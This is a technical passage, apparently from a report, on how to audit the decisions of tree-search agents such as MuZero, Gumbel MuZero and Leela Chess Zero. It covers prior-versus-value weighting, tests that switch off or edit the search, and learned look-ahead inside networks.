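The table assumes both search values are fixed from the start. In a real search, values change as returns come in, and an action has no estimate before its first visit. If unvisited actions start at a value of zero, as they did for the delivery robot, the search does not try the second action until its 100th simulation, so a search of 50 simulations would never find that it was worth 0.60. In a longer search, the second action makes up its missing visits within about 20 more simulations, so the figures for 200 simulations and above hardly change.

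### Why visits lag behind values

Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts do worse than the exact solution when the budget is small.

The first is delay. Suppose that after 50 simulations, when the first action has 45 visits and the second has 5, new discoveries raise the second action's value to 0.90. The exact solution would immediately give the second action 61%, but it would take 41 more simulations, all through that action, to make it the most visited. The rise to 0.90 would also take time, since a search value is an average.

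Visit counts are also whole numbers. With five simulations, an action can have 20% or 40% of the visits but nothing in between, so the counts are a crude record of a policy.

The third reason is that AlphaZero trains its prior to match the visit counts, which can only show an improvement for actions that the search tried at least once. Without added noise, the selection formula has no randomness, so the search will keep missing an action that needs a large budget to get its first visit.

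To test whether the lag matters, Grill and colleagues modified a scaled-down MuZero to use the exact solution for acting, searching and training. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified agent did much better than the original with 5 simulations per step, but the two scored about the same with roughly 24 or more. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target.

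Acting on the exact solution removes the delay but keeps the prior's influence. In the two-action example, an agent that sampled from the exact solution after 50 simulations would still choose the lower-valued action 89% of the time.

### A search that does worse than its prior

A search is supposed to improve on the choice the network would make alone. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that AlphaZero's search can fail to do this when it does not visit every action at the root. In the paper's example, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples from the prior earns 0.2 on average. An agent that uses two simulations to search the two most probable actions finds that both are worth 0, picks one of them and earns nothing. AlphaZero's selection formula, without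 noise, visits the same two actions.

Every number in that tree would be correct, and the agent's action would follow from those numbers. The agent would still do worse than if it hadn't searched, because the tree left out the only good action.

During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that it sometimes tries other actions. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee an improvement either, because the noise can spoil a prior that was already optimal.

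### The Gumbel remedy

Danihelka and colleagues replaced several of AlphaZero's rules to make Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero. Their search begins by choosing which actions to consider. For each action, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior. Taking the action with the highest total is equivalent to sampling one action from the prior. Taking the m actions with the highest totals is equivalent to sampling m actions without replacement, so no action is drawn twice.

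The program then simulates these candidates and picks the one with the highest

g(a) + log prior(a) + w · Q(a)

where w is a positive weight. It uses the same g(a) as before, and the guarantee depends on this. The action with the highest g(a) + log prior(a) is what the agent would have done by sampling from the prior, and it is always among the candidates. Adding w · Q(a) can only move the choice to an action with a higher value. If the values are right, the agent therefore does at least as well on average as the prior. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to continuous actions, states the same condition: the improvement depends on reliable value estimates and correct backups.

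In the three-action example, two samples without replacement include the good action 48.6% of the time. With a large w, the agent picks the good action whenever it is a candidate, so it earns 0.486 on average. It would average 0.2 by sampling from the prior and 0 by searching only the two most probable actions.

When there are enough simulations to visit candidates more than once, the program allocates the simulations by sequential halving. It splits them equally among several rounds, divides each round's share equally among the remaining candidates, and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to text generation, gives an example with 8 candidates and 24 simulations. Each of the three rounds has 8 simulations, so each candidate gets one in the first round, the remaining four get two each in the second, and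 the last two get four each in the third.

AlphaZero's selection formula comes from problems where the result of every trial counts, as when a gambler chooses between slot machines. In a search, simulated moves use computing time but have no other consequence for the agent, and only the final choice matters. Sequential halving suits search better because it concentrates on finding the best action by the end.

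An auditor also needs more than the visit counts to check the agent's choice. In the example with 24 simulations, both finalists end with 7 visits, so the most-visits rule gives a tie. The decision depends on the last comparison of scores, which the auditor can recompute only with the prior, the weight w and the random numbers. For 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues set the random numbers to zero when they evaluated the agent, which makes the check easier. During training, though, they found it useful to sample actions in proportion to visits.

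The weight is

w = (c_visit + visits to the most visited action) × c_scale

For Go, Danihelka and colleagues set c_visit to 50 and c_scale to 1. If the program searches both actions in the two-action example with 50 simulations, each gets 25 visits and w is 75. The second action then gains 75 × 0.10, or 7.5, from its higher value, while the first gains log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9, from its higher prior. The program chooses the second action about 99% of the time, and always if the random numbers are zero. With a c_scale of 0.1, the value used for Atari, the second action gains only 0.75 from the same gap in value, and the program chooses the first action about 90% of the time. (On Atari the program also rescales the values, which can widen the gap.) Changing c_scale can therefore reverse the decision without changing any value on the display.

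Gumbel MuZero fills in a value for each action the search didn't visit, based on an estimate of what the prior would earn on average. It then uses these "completed" values, along with the searched ones, to train the prior towards a policy proportional to prior(a) · exp(w · Q(a)). An unvisited action thus counts as about average instead of worthless. A display should mark the filled-in values, because no simulation produced them.

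On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on full-size Go, and its chess version performed about as well as AlphaZero. The old rules work well with many simulations, so the case for replacing them is strongest for agents that have to decide quickly or choose among many actions.

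### Rules from 2026

Gumbel MuZero applies the same weight w to the value of every action, however many simulations support it. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, argue that the weight should depend on how uncertain each value is. Their rule makes an action's new probability proportional to

prior(a) · exp((Q(a) − V) / η(a))

V is the average search value under the prior, and η(a) increases with the uncertainty about action a. In tree search, this uncertainty is assumed to be inversely proportional to the action's visit count. A high value from two simulations therefore moves the action's probability only a little from the prior, much less than the same value from 200 simulations would.

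In 9×9 Go, agents trained with this rule were on average 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, enough to win about 65% of games. The lead grew to 277 points when the network also predicted a separate value for each action, which gave the search better estimates for actions it had not visited. Oren and colleagues also compared the search rules using identical networks in Go and chess. The new rule with the extra predictions was strongest at every simulation budget. Without those predictions, it did worse than the Gumbel rule at 8 and 24 simulations, two of the smallest budgets, though the comparison used the same settings for all budgets.

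An auditor would need both the values and their uncertainty estimates to reproduce a decision under this rule. Subtracting V also matters. In an example from Oren and colleagues, two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the estimate for the worse one is more certain. Without the subtraction, the rule gives the worse action 99.9% of the probability.

Frankston and Howard's method, RMCTS, separates visits from decisions altogether. It distributes simulations according to the prior alone and computes Grill and colleagues' exact solution at every node, from the leaves up to the root. Because the prior determines in advance where the simulations will go, the program can evaluate many positions at once. When searching from a single position, RMCTS was often more than 40 times faster than the usual search, and networks trained with it reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

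In one of their examples, the agent can go left for a certain reward of 1, or right to a second choice between −3 and 2. The prior is uniform, so both actions at the root get 501 simulations. The final policy still gives going right a probability of 98.4%, because the agent would choose the 2 when it got there. The visit counts at the root don't show which action is better, and an auditor who used them to explain the decision would be wrong.

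*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that completed values can give a large probability to actions the search never visited, which may be disastrous where one bad move ends the game or sends a robot off a ledge. In the three-action example, if the value network correctly estimates 0.2 for the position and the search has visited only the two worthless actions, Danihelka and colleagues' estimate fills in 0.067 for the third. With their Go settings, the resulting policy gives that unvisited action a probability of 88%. The action happens to be the good one here, but the search has no evidence for that. Oren and colleagues use the full policy for training but restrict execution to actions the search has visited, so every action the agent takes has been simulated at least once.

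The table compares the main rules on the two-action example with 50 simulations, assuming that the values stay fixed and that the agent samples whenever its rule produces probabilities.

| Decision rule | Visits to second action | Action executed | Agrees with the higher search value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visits | 5 | First | No |
| Exact solution, usual search | 5 | First, 89% of the time | Usually not |
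| RMCTS | 2 or 3 | First, 90% of the time | Usually not |
| Gumbel, c_scale = 1 | 25 | Second, 99% of the time | Almost always |
| Gumbel, c_scale = 0.1 | 25 | First, 90% of the time | Usually not |
| Highest search value | 5 | Second | Always |

Only the last rule guarantees that a list of search values explains the action. For the others, a fair display would show the prior next to each value and how the rule weights the two.

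### The case for a strong prior

The agent should not always take the action with the highest value, because the prior summarises earlier searches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each improved network also guides the next search. A prior of 0.95 may therefore draw on thousands of searches in similar situations, which provide much more evidence than 50 new simulations.

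The new search values may also be wrong. Suppose individual returns in the two-action example are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 5 visits to the second action and 45 to the first, a gap of 0.10 is only 0.7 standard errors. If the actions were equally good, the second would come out at least that far ahead about a quarter of the time. After 800 simulations, with about 477 visits to the second action and 323 to the first, the same gap is more than 4 standard errors, and by then the most-visits rule has switched to the second action.

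Danihelka and colleagues trained Gumbel MuZero with c_scale settings from 0.01 to 100 on Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the screen does not show everything the agent needs to know. The agent performed worse at the large settings, where the search values outweigh the prior. A strong prior may also help by keeping the search in situations that the model predicts well.

This defence is weaker for actions that the prior has always rated low. Earlier searches trained the prior, but earlier versions of the prior also guided those searches. An action may therefore have a low probability only because searches rarely or never visited it. The noise that AlphaZero adds during training and the random candidates in the Gumbel method both reduce this risk, but neither guarantees that the agent has tested every action adequately. A displayed prior of 0.05 doesn't show whether thousands of simulations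 support it or none do.

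## Testing whether the search changed the decision

A strong prior can settle a decision, but an auditor needs evidence that it did so in a particular case. There are four main tests, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Compare the executed action with the action the policy prior rated highest.
2. Switch the search off, let the agent act from its prior, and compare the results.
3. Keep the search, but give every action the same prior probability.
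4. Edit a value or delete a branch, and check whether the action changes as the tree implies.

### Comparing the action with the prior

If the log includes the prior, an auditor can count how often the agent's action differed from the one the prior ranked highest. The search probably caused each difference, but a random draw or a later override could also have done so. The auditor should therefore recompute the action from the tree before attributing a difference to the search.

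For an agent that samples its actions, it is better to compare probabilities:

change = ½ · Σ |final(a) − prior(a)|

The change from the prior to the agent's final action probabilities is 0 if the search left every probability the same and 1 if it moved all the probability to other actions. In the previous section's two-action example, the prior gave the first action a probability of 0.95, but the search rated the second higher. If the agent samples actions in proportion to their visits, the change is 0.06 after 50 simulations and 0.55 after 800.

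Agreement between the prior and the executed action is harder to interpret. The agent may have been going to take that action whatever the search found, or it may have been able to switch if the search had favored another. Because the prior learned from earlier searches, successful training should also produce frequent agreement, and the choice may have come from those searches instead of the one shown in the tree.

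An auditor can partly separate these cases by calculating how different the values would have had to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, the delivery robot's prior gave left 0.95, and the search rated left at 0.8 and right at 0.5. Suppose the robot takes the most visited action, and assume again that c is 1.25 and the values are fixed. With 50 simulations, right gets more visits only if its value exceeds left's by about 0.31, so with right still at 0.5, left would have had to fall below 0.19. With 800 simulations, a lead of 0.08 is enough, so left would only have had to fall below 0.42. The display shows 0.8 against 0.5 in both cases, but the 50-simulation search had much less chance of changing the decision.

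### Switching the search off

The log can show that the search changed an action, but not whether the change helped. To find out, the auditor can run the agent on the same tasks with and without search and compare the scores. Comparing the two runs action by action makes little sense, because they reach different situations once their actions first differ.

In the main historical study, Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks. These were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and the simulated control tasks Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. The agents ran 10 simulations per decision in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

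MuZero uses search to compute the targets that train its prior, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions when tested. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

| Version | Search for training targets | Search for acting in training | Search for acting in tests | Median score |
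|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The last two rows show the effect of turning search off, since those versions differ only in how they act after training. Without a tree at decision time, the agent kept about 90% of its score. In a separate comparison on the seven tasks other than Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Search at test time helped slightly in most tasks but was crucial in Acrobot and Go.

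More search did not help much. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 points below the score at the usual budget. Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, but the median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator gives the agent information it could not normally have, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

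They also tested Minipacman agents in mazes the agents had not seen in training. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. Search with the simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on only a few mazes. How much search contributes therefore depends on the situation as well as the agent, so an auditor should measure it in the conditions where the agent will be used.

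On most of these tasks, a tree built at decision time would have explained little of the agent's success, because the agent lost little when that search was turned off. Search was still important to the agent. The One-Step version scored less than half as much as full MuZero, and most of the difference came from search during training.

### What search adds in newer agents

More recent measurements vary widely. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two agents for continuous control, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, with and without a planner that refines sampled three-step action sequences. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. The largest gain was 273 points, on a humanoid walking task, but planning lowered the score by 349 points on a task in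 which a simulated dog has to stand. Planning made TD-MPC2 worse on four of five tasks from another collection, Gym.

Adding the same planner to MR.Q lowered its scores on 16 of the 17 tasks, even though MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The planner also gathered MR.Q's training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search at test time. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the drop in scores to value estimates that were too high when the planner chose the actions.

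*Motus2* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison for a robot with dexterous hands. Planning raised average success from 65.0% to 67.5%, and from 72.5% to 75.0% after further training of the policy. The further training added 7.5 points with or without planning. Each average covers two tasks with 20 trials each, so planning added only one success in 40 trials, which could easily be chance.

Even a clear gain from planning doesn't show which part of the planning produced it. The planner in *MA-WAM* (2026) draws eight candidates from the policy and executes the one that a learned model ranks highest. To isolate the effect of the ranking, the researchers also tried picking one of the eight at random. Picking the highest-ranked candidate did consistently better, and planning helped most when the policy had room to improve and the ranking was reliable.

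The same kind of control gave a different result in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026). The planners in this study score thousands of action sequences and gradually narrow them down. After a small search, the top-scored plan did far better than another surviving plan, but after a wide search the two succeeded at similar rates. By then the search had removed most of the bad plans, and the final ranking made little difference. A display that explained the choice by comparing the final scores would leave out this earlier filtering.

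Some agents search for only some of their actions. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied AlphaZero-style agents in games that keep moving while the agent plans. Until a search finishes, the agent acts directly from its network's prior, so in a four-frame search it takes three actions from the prior and then one from the tree. A small added network chooses how long to search. In Tetris, it chose one-frame searches almost only on nearly empty boards and longer ones on crowded boards. The agent scored 45.6, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed search length.

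### Reporting disagreements separately

An average over all decisions can hide a large effect on a few of them. If the agent executes the prior's first choice whenever the search does not override it, then

average gain = share of decisions overridden × average gain on those decisions

Suppose the search overrides the prior in 60 of 1,000 decisions. The auditor restores a simulator to each of those 60 situations, tries both the search's choice and the prior's choice, and lets the agent continue normally from each. The override raises the chance of success by 0.25 in 40 cases and lowers it by 0.20 in the other 20. The average gain is 0.10 over the 60 overridden decisions but only 0.006 over all 1,000. An auditor who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the search had no effect, and would miss the 40 decisions it improved and the 20 it made worse.

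Auditors should report how often the prior and the search disagree, and give the results for those decisions separately. When the two agree, it is worth reporting how large a change in the values would have reversed the choice.

One example is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek ran it on 23,601 puzzles where the prior's first choice was correct and 8,648 where it was wrong. The table gives the share of puzzles in which Leela played the correct first move. With one node, Leela plays the prior's first choice.

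| Puzzles | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes | 800 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior wrong | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Prior right | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% | 100% |

Search corrected most of the prior's mistakes and almost never replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. Across the two groups combined, searching 800 nodes raised the success rate from 73% to 99%, but the size of that gain depends on how many puzzles of each kind are in the set.

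These mistakes may have been easier to correct than most. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles where the network gave every later winning move a probability above 50%, so the search mainly had to try the right first move. Each puzzle also has one clearly best line, unlike many positions in ordinary games.

### Giving every action the same prior

A uniform prior gives the search no initial preference among the actions. With this prior, the second action in the two-action example gets about 64% of the visits after 50 simulations, instead of 11%, and becomes the most visited. Since the values are the same in both searches, the first action's prior of 0.95 must have decided the original choice. The auditor can also weaken the prior gradually, and in this example the decision switches when the first action's prior falls below about 0.65.

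If the action stays the same under a uniform prior, the search can support it without the original prior. This is good evidence, although the value network learned from the same games as the original prior and may share its biases. The auditor should also state whether the prior was uniform only at the root or throughout the tree, because if only the root was changed, the original prior still guided the search below it.

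A changed action is more ambiguous. The prior may have led to a choice that the values did not support, as in the example, or the search may not have been able to find good actions without the prior.

Hamrick and colleagues tested an agent that used breadth-first search, which expands the tree level by level without using the prior, and then took the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, but the agent still did much worse than the prior alone.

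The same thing happened when the search used the real simulator, so errors in the learned model could not be the main cause. Hamrick and colleagues blame a mismatch between the prior and the value network. The value estimates for actions with a low prior are more likely to have large errors, because the agent rarely takes those actions in training. A search guided by the prior mostly avoids them, but a breadth-first search tries them all and can pick one whose estimated value is too high. With a learned model, a uniform prior can also lead the search into states that the model predicts badly.

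Chang and colleagues describe a further difficulty that arises even with perfect predictions. Suppose there are A actions at each step and only one sequence of n actions keeps success possible. If a planner samples m sequences at random, the probability that it finds the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

With 10 actions available at each step, 1,000 random samples have about a 63% chance of including a particular three-step sequence, but only a one in ten million chance of including a particular ten-step sequence. Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than random sampling because it uses the values it finds along the way. Still, a poor result without the prior may only mean that the budget was too small for an unguided search.

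### Editing the tree

The most direct test is to change the tree and see what the agent does. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test of faithfulness, called erasure, for language software. Some explanations mark the words that supposedly mattered most to a decision. If such an explanation is faithful, deleting those words should change the decision, and deleting unimportant ones should not.

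They also advise against using correct answers to judge faithfulness, since an explanation of a mistake can be faithful. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's new action with the one the edited tree implies, regardless of whether either action is good.

For example, suppose the delivery robot runs 20 simulations at its junction. Six go left and have an average value of 0.50. Fourteen go right. One of these stops at the end of the corridor, with a value of 0.60. Nine continue through a door and average 0.80, and four take the stairs and average 0.45. The search value for right is

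(0.60 + 9 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.45) / 14 = 0.69

The robot goes right and, according to the display, takes the action with the highest search value. The prior also favours right, so the robot might be ignoring the tree. The auditor can test this with three edits.

| Edit | New value of right | Value of left | Action the tree implies | Action if the robot ignores the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.50 | Right | Right |
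| Delete the stairs | 0.78 | 0.50 | Right | Right |
| Delete the door | 0.48 | 0.50 | Left | Right |
| Lower the door's average to 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 | Left | Right |

Only the last two edits can expose a robot that ignores its tree. Deleting the stairs is still useful as a control, because a robot that reacts erratically to any edit might also turn left when the door disappears. Over many decisions, the auditor should report how often the action changed when it should have and how often it stayed the same when it should have. The auditor can also look for the value at which the action changes. In this tree, the robot should switch to left when the door's average falls below 0.51.

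If an agent chooses actions by a fixed formula, editing the finished tree and reapplying the formula only repeats the arithmetic of the reconstruction check. The edit is more informative when a neural network reads the tree and chooses the action. But a heavily edited tree may be unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's response to it may reveal little about its normal decisions, so small edits are safer.

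With other agents, the auditor can make the edit before the search and run the search again, which may give a different answer. Suppose the auditor blocks the door, and the search uses the spare simulations to find a lift beyond the stairs. If the move right then gets 12 visits, 11 of them by the stairs with an average of 0.62, its value is 0.62 and the robot still goes right. The door explained the robot's preference in the original tree, but the robot would have gone right without it.

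The auditor also has to rerun the search if the robot's rule is to take the most visited action. Lowering the door's value in the finished tree would leave the visit counts at 14 and 6, so the robot would still go right. In a new search, the lower value would send more simulations to the left.

Deleting one branch at a time can miss overlapping reasons. If going right led to two equally good doors, the robot might still go right after either door was deleted but turn left after both were deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg note that erasure tests usually assume that each part contributes independently, which is often false in a search tree.

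### Planning inside the network

The search-off test treats the prior as the choice the agent would make without planning. But the network that computes the prior may have learned to look ahead on its own, and the search tree would not show this.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with its tree search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They changed each position slightly, such as by removing a piece, in a way that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position again, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the changed position. A large effect on the output meant the network depended on the information stored at that square.

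One important square was where the player's own next move after the current one would land. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55. A simple classifier, called a probe, predicted that future move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

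Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so the network may rely on simpler patterns in other positions. They also did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process board states up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

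Some agents that were never given a search procedure also plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that had no explicit model of the game but did have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained probes on the network to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step there and which way it would push a box from there. Together, these predictions formed routes that the agent extended and revised before it moved.

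To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's internal numbers to represent the long route. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for edits based on random probes. When the agent had to push a box along the route, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. Editing the first layer had a weaker effect on box routes, with rates of 56.2% and 31.5%.

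In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the plan redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of attempts, or in 82.5% of cases if success in any alternative direction counted. Giving the agent six extra steps of thinking time at the start of a level raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The researchers found little evidence that the agent compares several complete plans by their value, though they had low confidence in that conclusion.

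*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later located the plan more precisely, in 59 channels of the network that hold future paths. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing it from only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. When a path meets an obstacle, negative signals spread back along it and remove its last steps, so that another path can form.

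These results limit what we can conclude from turning the search off. If an agent plays just as well without its tree, the tree contributed little, but the agent may still have planned inside its network. Its displayed tree would then be a poor guide to the planning that led to the action.

Look-ahead inside a network does not always determine the output either. In the 8,648 puzzles that Leela's prior got wrong, an intermediate layer had preferred the correct move, but the final output favoured another. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked. The later layers had shifted the preference towards safer moves, often away from a winning sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An auditor who finds a plan inside a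 network therefore needs to change the plan and check whether the action changes too, as Bush and colleagues did.

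## Checking what the tree leaves out

An auditor can delete or edit only branches that are in the tree. Every search tree leaves out most of what could happen, and people who ask "why not?" are often asking about something the tree left out.

Suppose the delivery robot turns right at its junction and gets stuck behind a cart. Somebody might ask why it didn't turn round and go back. If the search never tried that action, the tree contains no value for it, and the explanation is that the policy prior or some other filter kept the search from trying it. Somebody might also ask why the robot didn't allow for a floor polisher that starts work a minute later. If the search looked only 30 seconds ahead, no branch covers the polisher, and the value at the last node is the only estimate of what happens afterwards. A third question is why the robot didn't take the left corridor. This is the only one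 of the three that the log can answer, because the search did try the left corridor, although the screen doesn't show it.

Lu and colleagues propose a system in which a language model interprets a user's question, finds the relevant part of the recorded tree and writes an answer based on it. That could work well for the question about the left corridor. For the other two questions, the right answer is that the search provides no evidence. An auditor can test such a system by asking about actions they know are missing from the tree.

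A missing branch can also mean that the action was impossible. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (Bustin and Goldman, 2024) shows a search tree for a simulated car with seven possible actions. Six appear at the root, and their visits add up to 99, which is every simulation after the first. The seventh, moving left, is absent, and the picture doesn't show whether the car had no lane on its left or the search never tried the move. A log should therefore list every available action, including those with no visits.

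### Counting the gaps in Tug of War

Lam and colleagues' Tug of War agent keeps a fixed number of actions for each player in each round of its search tree, so an auditor can count what is missing. The tree's 3,000 leaves come from 200 pairs of actions in the first round (20 of the agent's against 10 of the opponent's), each followed by 15 pairs (5 × 3) in the second. The number of actions available to the agent at the root depends on how many ways it can spend its currency. If it has 20,000 possible actions, the search compares one in a thousand of them. If the opponent also has 20,000, the tree contains 200 of the 400 million possible first-round pairs.

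Leaving out the opponent's actions is more dangerous than leaving out the agent's own. Suppose the worst of the ten replies in the tree leaves the agent with a 0.6 chance of winning, and a reply the ranker discarded would leave it with 0.2. Minimax search takes the lowest value among the opponent's replies, so the tree rates the agent's action at 0.6 when it should be 0.2. Leaving out one of the agent's own actions can only hide a better option.

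The same network ranks the actions and scores the leaves. If it underrates some kind of action, the search discards that action at the root, and the leaf scores also don't reflect how useful it would be later. A wider search could keep the action at the root, but it wouldn't correct the leaf scores.

Doubling both numbers at the root is still worth trying. This raises the count to 12,000 leaves, and the auditor can see whether the action changes. The auditor could also pick 100 of the discarded actions at random and make the search evaluate them. If none of them beats the chosen action, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the discarded actions would. But 3% of 20,000 is 600 actions, so this test is much better at detecting a generally poor ranker than a single missed opportunity. If the test does find a better action, its new value does not explain why the agent did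 not choose it, because the ranker had discarded it before the search could evaluate it.

The depth limit leaves out even more. Each round lasts 30 seconds, so the two-round tree covers one minute of a game that can last 20. The only reward comes at the end, so early in the game the leaf scores are the agent's only information about winning. The auditor can check these scores by running another two-round search from the last state of the principal variation and of each of its closest rivals, then comparing the results with the original scores. Each extension adds 3,000 leaves, so extending every leaf would add 9 million.

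### How long an unlikely action waits

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a ranker to discard actions, because a low prior can have the same effect. In the selection formula, an unvisited action scores its starting value plus c · prior · √N, and the search tries it once this exceeds the best rival's score. For a small prior, that happens after roughly

N = (gap / (c · prior))²

simulations, where the gap is the rival's value minus the starting value.

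With a prior of 0.001, a c of 1.25, a starting value of 0 and a rival worth 0.5, the gap divided by c · prior is 0.5 / 0.00125, or 400, and 400 squared is 160,000. The table is slightly more exact because it includes the rival's own bonus.

| Prior | First visit after about |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 simulations |
| 0.01 | 1,800 |
| 0.001 | 162,000 |
| 0.0001 | 16 million |

With 800 simulations, any action with a prior below about 1.5% would get no visits, and with 50 the threshold rises to about 7.5%. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges in a footnote that MuZero visits only the moves with high priors when it has few simulations.

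The wait depends heavily on the settings. If unvisited actions started with a value of 0.4 instead of 0, the action with a prior of 0.001 would wait about 8,300 simulations. MuZero's exploration weight grows during a long search, which would reduce the original wait to about 44,000 simulations, still 55 times MuZero's usual budget for a board-game move. The action's true value doesn't affect any of these figures, so an action that wins at once waits as long as one that loses at once, unless the network has given it a higher prior.

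The best-known case is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, lost the fourth game of its Go match against Lee Sedol. The turning point was Lee's 78th move. DeepMind's account of the match puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. With the settings in the table, the search wouldn't try a reply with that prior until 16 million simulations had reached the position where the opponent can play it. AlphaGo's settings were different, and without the log nobody can tell how far it had searched the move. But the game shows that the tree's estimates can mislead a reader after such a surprise. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote at the time that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

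### When the program draws its candidates at random

Some agents have too many actions to list. A simulated humanoid in Hubert and colleagues' experiments has 56 action dimensions, each with a range of settings. Their program, Sampled MuZero, draws K actions at random whenever it adds a node, usually with probabilities given by the prior, and searches only those.

Searching only a sample of the actions weakens the program surprisingly little. A full-size Go board has 362 possible actions, including a pass, and with K = 50 the program came close to a version that could search all of them. On Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, 2 samples were too few but 3 were nearly enough. These results come from one training run per setting.

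A strong agent can still have a very incomplete tree, though. The probability that K draws all miss an action is (1 − prior)^K. For the values of K in the Go experiment, that gives:

| Samples (K) | Chance of missing an action with prior 0.05 | Chance of missing an action with prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46% | 86% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

At K = 50, where the program plays almost as well as the full version, a move with a 1% prior is missing from most trees. The program also adds noise at the root, so the real figures there would differ somewhat.

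Sampling also makes the tree harder to repeat. If two searches of the same position each draw 15 samples, an action with a prior of 0.05 will appear in one tree but not the other about half the time. Gumbel MuZero has the same problem because it also draws its candidates at random. Hubert and colleagues prove that estimates based on the sampled actions converge to the values for the full set as the number of samples, K, grows, but their spread shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

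The displayed prior also needs a label. When the program samples actions from the prior, it replaces the prior in the selection formula with the share of draws each action received. An action with a prior of 0.30 that comes up in 5 of 20 draws has a value of 0.25 in the formula. An auditor who recomputes the search with 0.30 will get the wrong visit counts.

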